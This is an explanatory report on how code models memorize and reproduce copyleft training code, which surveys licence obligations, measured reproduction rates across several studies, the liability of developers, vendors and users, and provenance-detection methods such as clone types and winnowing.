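# Detecting memorized copyleft code in AI output and deciding who is liable

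## Copyleft licences, code models and the parties involved

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and a code model is one whose training data includes a large amount of source code. Programmers use code models through coding assistants, which finish a half-written function or write whole files on request. Much of the training code comes from open-source software, whose authors publish the source and let other people copy and change it under certain conditions. Models occasionally reproduce a passage of this code almost word for word. If the original has a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes the code to do so under the same terms, a firm may have no right to ship the passage in a closed-source product.

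A lawsuit over one such assistant, GitHub Copilot, has reached a US federal appeals court. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), the programmers who sued allege that its makers trained it on billions of lines of public code, including every available public repository on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software. They also allege that Copilot sometimes produces "essentially verbatim" copies of their work without the authors' names, copyright notices or licence terms.

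### Copyright and permission

In most countries, a program is copyrighted as soon as someone writes it. Other people then need the author's permission to copy, change or distribute the code, unless a legal exception applies. An author doesn't have to claim copyright, and one who doesn't want it has to give it up explicitly, as the Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* explains. The foundation wrote the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence.

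An open-source licence gives that permission to everyone and attaches conditions to it. Someone who ignores the conditions has no more permission than someone without a licence. Section 5 of GPL version 2, reproduced in the SPDX licence catalogue as *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, states that "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". Code that arrives without a licence notice is therefore not free to use at will, and the recipient doesn't know what the conditions are.

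Permissive licences require little more than keeping the copyright notice and licence text. Copyleft licences require more. GPL-2.0, for example, covers any "work based on the Program", which includes any work containing even part of the program, whether copied exactly or modified. Under section 2(b), anyone who distributes such a work must license all of it under the GPL, at no charge, to all third parties. Under section 3, anyone who distributes the compiled program must supply the complete source with it or, as the usual alternative, a written offer of the source valid for at least three years. Parts that the distributor wrote independently keep their own terms if distributed separately, but the GPL's terms also apply to them when they are distributed as part of the combined work.

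The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, holds that modules in the same executable file are definitely one program and that nobody may put GPL code into a proprietary system. It concedes that judges will ultimately decide what counts as combining two parts into one program.

### What the common licences ask for

*Licenses*, a guide on the website Choose a License, ranks open-source licences by number of conditions, with the AGPL at the top and MIT near the bottom. Seven common licences compare as follows, from fewest conditions to most.

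| Licence | Kind | Main duties | Act that triggers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Permissive | Include the copyright notice and licence text | Passing on copies or substantial portions |
| Apache-2.0 | Permissive | Include the licence, keep notices in the source, mark changed files, pass on any NOTICE file | Passing on copies or derivative works, as source or compiled code |
| MPL-2.0 | Copyleft for each file | Publish the source of every file that contains MPL code, under the MPL; other files may have other terms | Passing on copies |
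| LGPL-3.0 | Copyleft for the library | Publish the source of the library and any changes to it, under the LGPL or GPL; programs that only use its interface may have other terms | Passing on copies |
| GPL-2.0 | Copyleft for the whole work | License the whole work under GPL-2.0 and provide its source | Passing on copies |
| GPL-3.0 | Copyleft for the whole work | The same under GPL-3.0, with an express grant of patent rights from contributors | Passing on copies |
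| AGPL-3.0 | Copyleft for the whole work | The same under AGPL-3.0, and offer the source to people who use a modified version remotely | Passing on copies, or offering a modified version over a network |

Summaries like these assume that a programmer has chosen a library and knows its name, so they fit less well when a function comes from a model. For example, many firms treat the LGPL as safe for closed-source products, but the relief in the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Lesser General Public License* (2007) is for an application that uses an interface the library provides and is "not otherwise based on the Library". Pasting the body of a library function into a product is not use of an interface. A separate exception lets a compiled application include material from the library's header files (the files that declare its functions to other programs) under terms of the firm's choice. If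 that material goes beyond small items, such as inline functions of ten lines or fewer, the firm must also give notice of the library and enclose copies of the licences. The exception does not cover a function copied from the library's other source files.

The MPL imposes a narrower duty on someone who pastes in a function. Mozilla, the licence's publisher, defines the covered material to include any new file that contains MPL code, so the duty to publish source applies only to that file. Permissive licences also impose conditions. The MIT text, which Loyola University Chicago's *Open Source Licenses* quotes in full, requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", and SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* contains longer duties of the same sort. A model that leaves out the notice can therefore put its user in breach of a permissive licence too. That breach is much easier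 to fix, since adding the notice is usually enough and the product can stay closed source.

Whether code from two GPL projects can be combined depends partly on the licence version. Many projects offer their code under GPL-2.0 "or any later version", which lets a recipient choose GPL-3.0. Projects under GPL-2.0 alone don't allow this, and the Free Software Foundation's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* states that GPL-2.0 by itself is incompatible with GPL-3.0. If GPL-2.0-only code were added to a product that already contained GPL-3.0 code, the product could not satisfy both licences, even if its owner published all the source code.

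These obligations apply only when someone distributes a copy. GPL-2.0 places no restriction on running a program. According to the Free Software Foundation, a company's staff may change GPL code and install the result throughout the firm without owing anyone the source, because the firm is only making copies for itself. Giving a copy to a customer, or to a contractor for use off-site, is distribution. Running the modified program on a public web server creates no obligation to share the source, because the public never receives a copy.

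The foundation wrote the AGPL to close that last gap. Section 13, in SPDX's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0*, requires anyone who modifies the program to offer its source to all users who interact with it over a network. The duty applies only to modified versions, but a web service built around a copied AGPL function could count as one. The licence defines modifying as copying from or adapting "all or part of the work" in a way that needs copyright permission, other than making an exact copy of the work.

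None of these licences mentions machine learning. *Training on open source code* (2025), a Terms.Law guide by a California lawyer, points out that their duties apply mostly to distributing code, while training is mostly internal. The guide reported in December 2025 that no court had yet held that a model must be under the GPL because its developer trained it on GPL code. It describes a more immediate and ordinary risk, that a developer will paste a suggested function into a closed-source product.

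### How a code model comes to reproduce its training code

Developers begin by cutting each source file into tokens, short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. The model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn any run of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next in the file and shifts the weights a little so that this token becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training tries to reduce the quantity

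$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns. The sum reaches zero only when every token of the passage gets a probability of 1, which is to say when the model would write the passage out exactly. Nothing in the formula distinguishes picking up the grammar of Python from storing one person's function. Both bring the number down.

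When a programmer later types a function's name and arguments, the tool feeds them to the model, picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Tools generally allow some randomness, so a long exact copy is likely only if the model gives nearly every correct token a probability very close to 1. For a 400-token function, random sampling yields an exact copy about 2% of the time if each correct token has a probability of 0.99, and 67% of the time if each has a probability of 0.999.

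A model can assign such probabilities to text either because it has memorized the text or because the text is predictable from its surroundings. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a run of consecutive dates, which a model can complete perfectly from the context alone. Plenty of code is predictable in the same way, such as a standard loop or the usual lines for opening a file. Memorized code is code that a model can reproduce because it was in the training data, not because it is predictable.

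Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, test for memorization by comparing a model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the code in question. In practice they mostly used an earlier saved version of the same model. In one example, they gave both versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, the opening line of a function that contains fixed values for particular cities. The version trained on the function wrote code whose results matched the original's on 80% of test inputs, while the earlier version's code matched on none. Nobody could work out those values from the function's name, so the natural explanation is that the model memorized them. Yet the new code's wording and structure were quite different from the original's, so comparing the two texts would have missed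 the connection.

Repetition is one reason models memorize some code. Programmers copy popular files from project to project, and each further copy in the training data pushes the model's weights in the same direction. For Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced near-verbatim (the same text apart from small edits), Meeus and colleagues found an average of 4.76 textual near-duplicates in the training data, against 0.22 for functions it reproduced in neither wording nor behaviour. Where the model reproduced a function's behaviour in different words, the training data held an average of 83 functions with similar meaning but different text, against about 14 for the rest. These are correlations, since the researchers did not add or remove copies, but they suggest that repeating text or logic in the training data leads the model to reproduce it. Model size also matters. A version with 7 billion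 weights, trained on the same data, memorized up to 50% fewer functions near-verbatim, depending on the dataset.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models memorize complex and less common snippets as well as frequent ones, though mostly in approximate form. The problem persists in newer models. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test in which models build whole programs from a specification, some leading models produced code that overlapped heavily with the public original. Meeus and colleagues note that filtering out code without a permissive licence is difficult, so developers cannot easily keep copyleft code out of the training data.

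Code models tend to omit the licence notice when they reproduce copyleft code. The GPL's instructions recommend putting the notice at the start of each source file, with a pointer to the full terms elsewhere, and the MPL allows it to be in a separate file. A function may begin hundreds of lines below the notice. When a model completes that function, the probable next tokens are the function's next lines, and the notice is very unlikely to appear among them.

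*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* observes that models memorize licence texts, which recur in many repositories. But the same few paragraphs appear above thousands of unrelated programs, so a notice is only weakly associated with any one function. A licence header in a model's output is therefore poor evidence of where the code beneath it came from.

### The running example and the four parties

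A programmer asks a coding assistant for a function and accepts the 40 lines it writes. 36 of those lines match a function in a public GPL-2.0 project, apart from variable names. The programmer's employer plans to sell a product containing the function without releasing the product's source code.

The rights holder is whoever owns the copyright in the original function. In the Copilot case, the programmers who sued claim to be rights holders. A project with many contributors may have many rights holders. The Free Software Foundation asks contributors to its own programs to sign their copyright over to it, because its lawyers advised that simple ownership makes the GPL easier to enforce. A rights holder wants to know whether the 36 lines came from the project, whether anyone can prove it, and whom to pursue.

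The model developer is the organisation that trained the model, which for Copilot is OpenAI. It wants to know which passages its model can reproduce and whether it is liable for the training, the output or both. The tool vendor offers the assistant built on the model. For Copilot, this is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot together, and OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, so one company can hold both roles. A vendor's concerns are more contractual. It wants to know whether its similarity filter, which blocks or labels suggestions that match public code, would have caught the function, and whether its indemnity, a promise to pay a customer's costs if a third party sues, covers the result.

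"User" can mean the programmer who accepted the code or the employer that ships it, and their interests differ. The programmer may have to explain why nobody checked the code. The employer needs to know whether it can sell the product, how much it would cost to replace the function, and who pays if someone brings a claim before the function is replaced.

The evidence is split among these parties. Unless the training data is public, as it is for OLMo-3, only the developer can check whether it included the project. The rights holder has the original code but may never see the closed-source copy, and the employer who has that copy won't know an original exists without a search.

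The order of the employer's questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. The employer first needs to know how often models copy code, to judge how seriously to take the possibility. Next it has to find the source of the passage and work out whether the match reflects the model's training or just the usual way of writing such a function. Watermarks and text that authors planted in advance can sometimes help with that. Whether the match breaches the GPL is worth asking only after these steps. If it does, who pays depends on the law on model developers in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom, on the liability of vendors, employers and users, and on the wording of the vendor's indemnity. The employer also has to decide what to do with the 40 lines and how to keep out similar code in future.

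## Estimating how often models reproduce their training code

Published estimates of how often code models copy their training code range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to more than half of the prompts in a test. Most of the gap comes from how researchers set up their tests. Some recorded what a tool suggested to programmers doing their normal work. Others gave a model the opening of a known function and checked whether it wrote the rest the same way. Researchers also disagree about how similar code must be to count as a copy.

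### Early measurements

While GitHub was developing Copilot, nearly 300 of its employees used the tool in their daily work. GitHub (2021) collected the 453,780 Python suggestions they received. An automatic filter compared each suggestion with the training data and kept those that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with it. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, and spacing didn't matter. An average line of code has about 10 such words, so the threshold was around six lines.

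The filter kept 473 suggestions. The engineer who ran the study removed near-repeats and sorted the remaining 185 by hand. Of these, 144 were things like lists of prime numbers, long repetitive sequences or the standard way to use a library. The other 41, which GitHub called recitations, overlapped with the training code in a more specific way. They amount to one suggestion in 11,000, or one for every 10 weeks that a programmer used the tool (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks). At that rate, a firm with 50 programmers would see about five a week.

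The result depends heavily on the hand-sorting, since counting all 185 matches would make the rate more than four times as high. GitHub had a good reason to leave out 144 of them, because a model can produce predictable code without having memorized it. But someone else could draw the line elsewhere, and GitHub published the matches so that people could check.

Every recited passage appeared in at least 10 different files of the training data, and 35 of the 41 appeared in more than a hundred. The most common was the text of the GPL, which occurred more than 700,000 times. Copilot suggested it to someone with an empty file. Most recitations came near the start of a file, when Copilot had little context. GitHub later made Copilot wait for a minimum amount of content before making suggestions, so users would no longer see some of these recitations.

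*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) summarises several academic studies of smaller models. Ciniselli and colleagues tested a model trained on over two million Java functions. About 10% of its predictions were type 1 clones of training code, meaning identical except for layout and comments, and around 80% were type 2 clones, which also differ in names. The share of clones fell sharply for more complex predictions, so much of this overlap was probably short, conventional code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models given the beginning of a passage from the training data sometimes supplied the original ending. This happened more often with passages that recurred in the data, with larger models and with longer outputs.

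CodeIPPrompt (2023) extended such tests to commercial products. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Analyzing generative AIs copyright crisis*, its developers found potential infringement in open models such as CodeGen and CodeParrot and also in Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but left it to the courts to decide what counts as a violation. Colombo and colleagues report that in these tests, models returned copyleft code more than 50% of the time when the prompt was the signature (the line that declares a function's name and inputs) of a function in the training set.

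Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, object to CodeIPPrompt's premise that a model should never produce licensed code. Copying a function can be lawful if the user meets the licence's conditions, so they measure both how often models copy code and whether a model can name the licence of the code it copied.

### Completing functions from known projects

To estimate how often models reproduce their training code, Xu and colleagues first needed a standard for distinguishing copying from coincidental similarity. They borrowed the legal idea of "striking similarity", a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation, and looked for a version that fits code. They tested WizardCoder, whose training data is public, on 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that were not in it. Each prompt contained everything in the file that introduces the function, including the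 comments at the top, the signature and the description, and the model had to write the body.

Text similarity alone didn't separate the two groups, because the model sometimes wrote a perfect match for a simple function it had never seen. The researchers settled on four conditions that must hold together:

- The original function's body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity is above 3, which means at least three decision points such as loops or "if" statements.
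- The generated code scores above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity.
- At least one comment is identical in both.

Of the functions from the training data, 24 met this standard, while none of the unseen functions did. When the researchers repeated the test with new functions and a second model, another 33 outputs met it, all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared these outputs with the original code, without knowing where either came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33 pairs.

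A match under this standard is therefore good evidence of copying, but the standard misses much of it, such as when an assistant copies a function but drops or rewords the comments. The perfect score on unseen code may also slightly overstate the standard's reliability. To make sure that the model hadn't seen those functions, the researchers discarded any that resembled something in the training data. This probably removed the functions that programmers tend to write alike, which are the most likely to match by chance.

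Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely reused files with a licence notice at the top. The proportion of strikingly similar outputs ranged from zero for GLM-4-9B to 2.17% for Codestral-22B. Among the three models best at coding, it was 1.12% for GPT-4o, 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

When an output met the standard, the researchers asked the model for the code's licence. GPT-4o answered correctly for 74% of its matches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 69% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for none. GPT-4o was correct for 85% of its permissively licensed matches, but Apache-2.0 covers 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark. A model that always answered "Apache-2.0" would have done about as well on those matches, if they had the same mix of licences as the rest of the permissively licensed functions.

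The copyleft results fit that explanation. The 14 models together produced only 25 strikingly similar copies of copyleft functions, between zero and six each. They named the right licence for two of these, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers. There are too few cases to measure any single model's accuracy on copyleft code reliably, but the results give no reason to think that a user can rely on the assistant for a warning.

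About 27% of the benchmark's functions are copyleft, but the models combined were about six times as likely to produce a strikingly similar copy of a permissively licensed function as of a copyleft one (0.95% against 0.16%). Some model developers try to keep copyleft files out of their training data, which may explain part of the difference. Copyleft functions may also have fewer duplicates, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

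Colombo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 7,347 copyleft Java functions of at least 10 lines, taken from 146 popular GitHub projects (at least 500 stars each). All the code dated from before the end of 2020, so GPT-4 could have seen it in training. For each function, they gave GPT-4 the signature and descriptive comment, collected five answers and compared them with the original. They used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores superficial changes such as new variable names, and treated a similarity above 0.7 as suspicious.

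With this prompt, more than 80% of the functions had a similarity of zero. The average similarity of the five answers exceeded 0.7 for 1.48% of functions, and at least one answer exceeded 0.7 for 3.35%. Both rates are far below the 50% from CodeIPPrompt, although both studies tested GPT-4 with function signatures. Different thresholds and numbers of attempts probably account for much of the gap, since counting the closest of the five answers instead of their average more than doubles the rate.

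The rates rose steeply when the prompt also included the rest of the class, the unit in which Java groups related functions. The average similarity then exceeded 0.7 for 9.73% of functions, and at least one answer exceeded it for 19.50%. Colombo and colleagues conclude that a programmer who accepts one copied function makes the next copy more likely. A prompt that contains almost the whole original class is an extreme case, in which someone is editing a copy of the project or has already accepted a lot of it. But much less context also raised the rate. The researchers took the functions that had matched when the prompt included the rest of the class and gave GPT-4 only the class's getters and setters as context. These are trivial functions that read or change one value. The share with an average similarity above 0.7 was 9.66%, compared with 4.12% when the model had only the signature and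 comment.

They also varied the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token. At temperature 0, where the answers barely vary, the closest of five answers exceeded the threshold for 2.05% of functions, against 3.35% at the default of 1. More randomness gives more chances to match the original. At the maximum of 2, the answers resembled the originals less, but such high settings also tend to produce worse code.

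Because the study has no reference model, some of its matches may not be memorized code in the strict sense. In its first example, GPT-4 wrote a function that scored 1.0 against the original and included the same message, "Too chaotic". But the function solves a puzzle from the practice site HackerRank that prescribes that message, and many people have published solutions. GPT-4 may well have memorized one of them, but the match is weak evidence that the code came from the copyleft project in the dataset.

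Adafruit, which makes electronics for hobbyists, tested models with its open-source code. According to AI Productivity's *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates*, Adafruit's managing director, Phillip Torrone, ran 332 probes on models with publicly downloadable weights. One of them, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, reproduced 53% of an example script word for word. Torrone found memorization rates 10 to 100 times higher for code than for text, and the overlap for textbook passages was about 0.15%.

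The 53% comes from one script and shouldn't be generalized to all 332 probes. Beginners' examples like this one are unusually easy to memorize because they circulate widely. A programmer writing a script to operate a particular device also has fewer choices than someone writing a textbook paragraph, so code would overlap more than prose even if models memorized nothing.

### Writing whole projects from a specification

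Newer models can write a complete program in one session, which leaves much more room for copying. *E2E-SWE*, which researchers at Meta published in October 2026, contains 186 tasks of this kind in 11 programming languages. Each task is based on a public GitHub project, and the median project is about 7,400 lines long. The model receives an empty workspace and a written specification of what the program must do. It has no access to the original code and no network connection to look it up. Hidden tests check whether the program works.

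The Meta researchers measured copying with 12-gram containment. They cut each file into tokens and listed every run of 12 consecutive tokens, moving forward one token at a time. If $G_{12}$ is the collection of runs in the generated code and $R_{12}$ the collection in the original, containment is the share of the generated runs that also occur in the original:

$$C = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}.$$

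Suppose a model writes a file of 40 tokens, which contains 40 − 12 + 1 = 29 runs of 12 tokens. If the first 30 tokens match the original and the other 10 are new, 30 − 12 + 1 = 19 runs match, and containment is 19/29, or 66%. If the model also changes a variable name at the 15th token, the 12 runs that include that token no longer match. Containment drops to 7/29, or 24%, although the model copied 29 of the first 30 tokens.

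Renaming variables therefore lowers containment sharply. In the function with 36 matching lines, renaming variables on every line would bring it close to zero. A high score means long stretches of identical text. Containment is the copied share of what the model wrote, and models usually wrote far fewer lines than the original has, so a score of 98% doesn't mean that the model reproduced 98% of the project. In a program of 5,000 lines, a single copied function of 40 lines would add less than one percentage point.

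The 13 models differed greatly. The table lists them by their highest containment on any task, based on one attempt per task. The share of tasks solved is averaged over four attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
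| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.34% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.51% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.50% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.78% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.60% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 15.83% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.09% | 0 | 0 |

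For Claude Fable 5, more than half of the generated code matched the original on 30 of the 186 tasks (16%). Eight models never reached that level. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly as many tasks as Fable 5, and no more than 15% of its code matched on any task. Copying didn't reliably improve results. Fable 5 was no more successful on its high-overlap tasks than on the others, while Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on such tasks and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Releases from the same developer can also differ widely, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did. The most likely reason is a change in the training data or in how often it repeats certain projects, but the study doesn't examine this.

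*E2E-SWE* has no reference model, so some of the overlap could come from the specifications or from conventional ways of writing such programs. Comparing the 13 models gives a rough check. They all received the same specifications, and eight stayed below 34% on every task, so neither the specifications nor convention can have forced a model to match more than half of its code. Memorization is by far the better explanation for scores above 90%.

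The study also doesn't break down its results by licence, so it doesn't show how many of Fable 5's 30 high-overlap projects are under the GPL and how many are under MIT. Rebuilding an existing public project is also an unusual request. A firm writing a new product would normally ask for something that doesn't already exist publicly as a whole, though its individual functions may well.

### Ordinary requests and prompts that quote the source

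Nearly all of these tests give the model something from the original, such as a signature, a comment or a description of what the program does. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much such hints matter. They studied three open models: Comma, a version of Comma trained further on Danish text, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Because all three models' training data is public, the researchers could search all of it for each output instead of guessing which document a model might copy.

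Researchers compared several kinds of prompt and counted how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. Prompts made of everyday sentences produced such a passage 0.4% to 0.9% of the time, depending on the model and the body of training data. The rate was 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences from unseen sources on topics close to the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt quoted the first 50 tokens of a training document.

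Barmina and colleagues condense each comparison into a score,

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c},$$

where $f_p$ is the rate with ordinary prompts and $f_c$ the rate with quoted ones. If ordinary prompts lead to copying 1% of the time and quoted ones 9% of the time, the score is 0.1, and a score of 0.5 means that quoting makes no difference. For long matches, ordinary sentences scored between 0.035 and 0.220. A test that quotes the source can thus overstate how often copying happens in everyday use by a factor of 4 to 30 or so.

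With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced a long passage of training text in 41.4% of its outputs, several times its rate with quoted text. The researchers inspected 100 of these passages and found that 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of Comma's unprompted passages were licences and code. This agrees with GitHub's 2021 finding that Copilot reproduced training code mostly in empty or nearly empty files. Copying seems to be most likely when the model has almost no context or when its context already contains part of the original, and so less likely when a programmer is halfway through an original piece of work.

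The three models are base models, which have not been trained to behave as assistants, and the prompts were ordinary sentences rather than programming requests. Assistant training could raise or lower the rates. Commercial assistants often have safeguards against reciting training text, though researchers have extracted such text from them too.

Barmina and colleagues also found that when a prompt quoted the start of a document, the model continued with the next 50 tokens of that document only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents. *LiCoEval*, *E2E-SWE* and the GPT-4 study compare each output with one particular original, so they miss anything the model copied from elsewhere.

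### Why the rates differ

The studies vary in what the model saw, in what counted as a copy and in what the percentage is a percentage of.

| Study | What the model saw | What counted as a copy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Employees' own unfinished code | A shared run of 60 "words", then human judgement | 0.009% of suggestions |
| Barmina and colleagues | Ordinary sentences | 50 identical tokens in a row | 0.4–2.8% of outputs |
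| Barmina and colleagues | The first 50 tokens of a training document | The same | 9.0–13.6% of outputs |
| Xu and colleagues | Everything that introduces a widely reused function | All four conditions for striking similarity | 0–2.17% of functions |
| Colombo and colleagues | Signature and comment of a copyleft function | Average JPlag similarity above 0.7 | 1.48% of functions |
| Colombo and colleagues | The same, with the rest of the class | The same | 9.73% of functions |
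| *E2E-SWE* | Specification of a public project | More than half of all 12-token runs | 0–16% of projects |

A rate per suggestion is bound to be tiny because many suggestions are only a line or two long, too short to contain a substantial copy. *E2E-SWE* instead measures whole projects and counts one only if most of its text matches, yet some models meet that threshold on one project in six. These models are also about five years newer than the one GitHub tested, and none of the studies ran old and new models on the same everyday work. The published numbers therefore can't show whether copying in normal use has become more or less common.

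Duplication in the training data raised the rate of reproduction in every study that examined it. In OLMo 3's main training data, the first 50 tokens of a long copied passage typically occurred 18 to 71 times, depending on the kind of prompt. But when Comma generated text without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data. The count of occurrences includes only exact repeats, so slightly edited copies in the training data may also have contributed.

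Larger models generally copy more. Meeus and colleagues found this when they compared two sizes of OLMo-3, and the 14 models in *LiCoEval* show a similar pattern. The five models with 7 to 9 billion weights each produced at most 20 strikingly similar functions, while Codestral, with 22 billion, produced 91. These models also had different training data, so size explains only part of the difference.

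A longer output is more likely to include a copied stretch, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues observed, but less likely to be copied from beginning to end. A full match is less likely to be a coincidence when the function is long, which is why *LiCoEval* ignores functions of 10 lines or fewer.

The effect of fame is harder to isolate because nearly all of these researchers chose popular code. The GPT-4 study required 500 stars, *LiCoEval* used the most widely reused files it could find, and the median project in *E2E-SWE* has 776 stars. Their rates probably overstate the risk for an obscure project, because its code has fewer duplicates. Even among well-known works, an average is a poor guide to any one of them. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured 200 books and found that memorization varied enormously by book and by model, and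 that some models had memorized entire books. They point out that most research reports averages, while copyright concerns specific works.

The rate of one in 11,000 applies to a random suggestion, so it is the wrong starting point for the employer, whose 40-line function is already known to match a GPL-2.0 project on 36 lines. GitHub's sorted matches are closer to the employer's situation. Of the 185 distinct suggestions that shared about six lines with the training data, 41 (22%) looked like recitations. A 36-line match is about six times as long, which makes copying much more likely, although GitHub's filter might never have flagged it because of the renamed variables.

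## Searching for the source of a generated passage

The employer in the example already knows that its function matches a GPL-2.0 project, but most firms have only the generated code and don't know whether an original exists. Finding one takes five steps: choosing a collection of code to search, removing differences that don't matter, finding a short list of candidates, ranking them, and deciding how close a match has to be.

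The model's own training data is the best collection to search, since a match there at least shows that the model could have learned the passage. Few developers make theirs available, though OLMo's is, and StarCoder2 was trained on a public dataset called The Stack v2. For most commercial assistants, the searcher has to use public repositories or the web. These probably contain much of the training data, but they also contain code published after the model was trained, some of which an assistant may have generated. A bigger collection is more likely to include the source but also produces more chance matches.

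### Four types of similar code

Researchers grade similar code on a scale of four clone types, which Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, apply to the output of code models. Type 1 clones differ from the original only in layout and comments, and type 2 clones also in names, data types or fixed values. A type 3 clone has added, deleted or changed statements, and a type 4 clone does the same job with different code. A five-line function shows the difference:

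```python
# Original
def total_due(items, rate):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price * item.count
    return total * (1 + rate)

# Type 1: new comment and spacing
def total_due(items, rate):
    total = 0    # before tax

    for item in items:
        total += item.price * item.count
    return total * (1 + rate)

# Type 2: new names
def invoice_sum(rows, tax):
    amount = 0
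    for row in rows:
        amount += row.price * row.count
    return amount * (1 + tax)

# Type 3: new names and edited statements
def invoice_sum(rows, tax):
    amount = 0
    for row in rows:
        if row.cancelled:
            continue
        amount += row.price * row.count
    return round(amount * (1 + tax), 2)

# Type 4: same result, different code
def invoice_sum(rows, tax):
    return (1 + tax) * sum(r.price * r.count for r in rows)
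```

Normalising code means rewriting it so that unimportant differences disappear. Removing comments and spacing makes the type 1 clone identical to the original. Replacing every name with the letter V does the same for the type 2 clone, because the line that adds up the prices becomes `V+=V.V*V.V` in both versions. Every other line that adds up products of two fields also becomes `V+=V.V*V.V`, so heavier normalisation finds more copies but also more coincidental matches.

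### Fingerprints and winnowing

Comparing a passage character by character with every file in a large collection would take too long. Many tools instead store a small set of numbers for each file, called a fingerprint, and look for files whose fingerprints overlap with the passage's. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the best-known way to choose these numbers. MOSS, a service used mainly to find copied programming assignments, uses a version of this method.

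The method first cuts the normalised text into k-grams, meaning every run of k consecutive characters. The paper's example is a line from a song, which becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun" without spaces and punctuation. With k = 5, these 21 letters give 17 k-grams, starting with "adoru", "dorun" and "orunr". A hash function then turns each k-gram into a number, and identical k-grams always get the same number. The first nine of the example's invented hashes are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 and 8.

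To calculate hashes quickly, the method treats the characters of a k-gram as the digits of a number in some base $b$. Each hash then follows from the one before it:

$$H(c_2 \dots c_{k+1}) = \left(H(c_1 \dots c_k) - c_1 b^{k-1}\right) b + c_{k+1}.$$

For example, in base 10 with k = 3, moving from 472 to 729 in the digits 4729 takes three operations: subtracting 400, multiplying by 10 and adding 9.

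Storing every hash would make the index larger than the files themselves, so winnowing keeps only some of the hashes. It moves a window of w consecutive hashes along the sequence one step at a time and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if several tie. With w = 4, the first six windows give the following result, counting positions from zero.

| Window | Hash kept | Position |
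|---|---|---|
| 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 3 |
| 74, 42, 17, 98 | 17 | 3 |
| 42, 17, 98, 50 | 17 | 3 |
| 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17 | 6 |
| 98, 50, 17, 98 | 17 | 6 |
| 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 | 8 |

Neighbouring windows often share their smallest hash, which the method stores only once. The full sequence of 17 hashes has 14 windows, which produce five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

If two files share a run of at least w + k − 1 characters, they have at least one fingerprint in common. A run of n characters contains n − k + 1 k-grams, so a run of w + k − 1 characters contains exactly w of them, enough to fill one window. That window has the same hashes in both files, so its smallest hash is the same and becomes a fingerprint of both. With k = 5 and w = 4, the guarantee begins at 8 characters. A shared run of 5 to 7 characters may also produce a common fingerprint, but a run of fewer than 5 can't, unless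 two different k-grams have the same hash.

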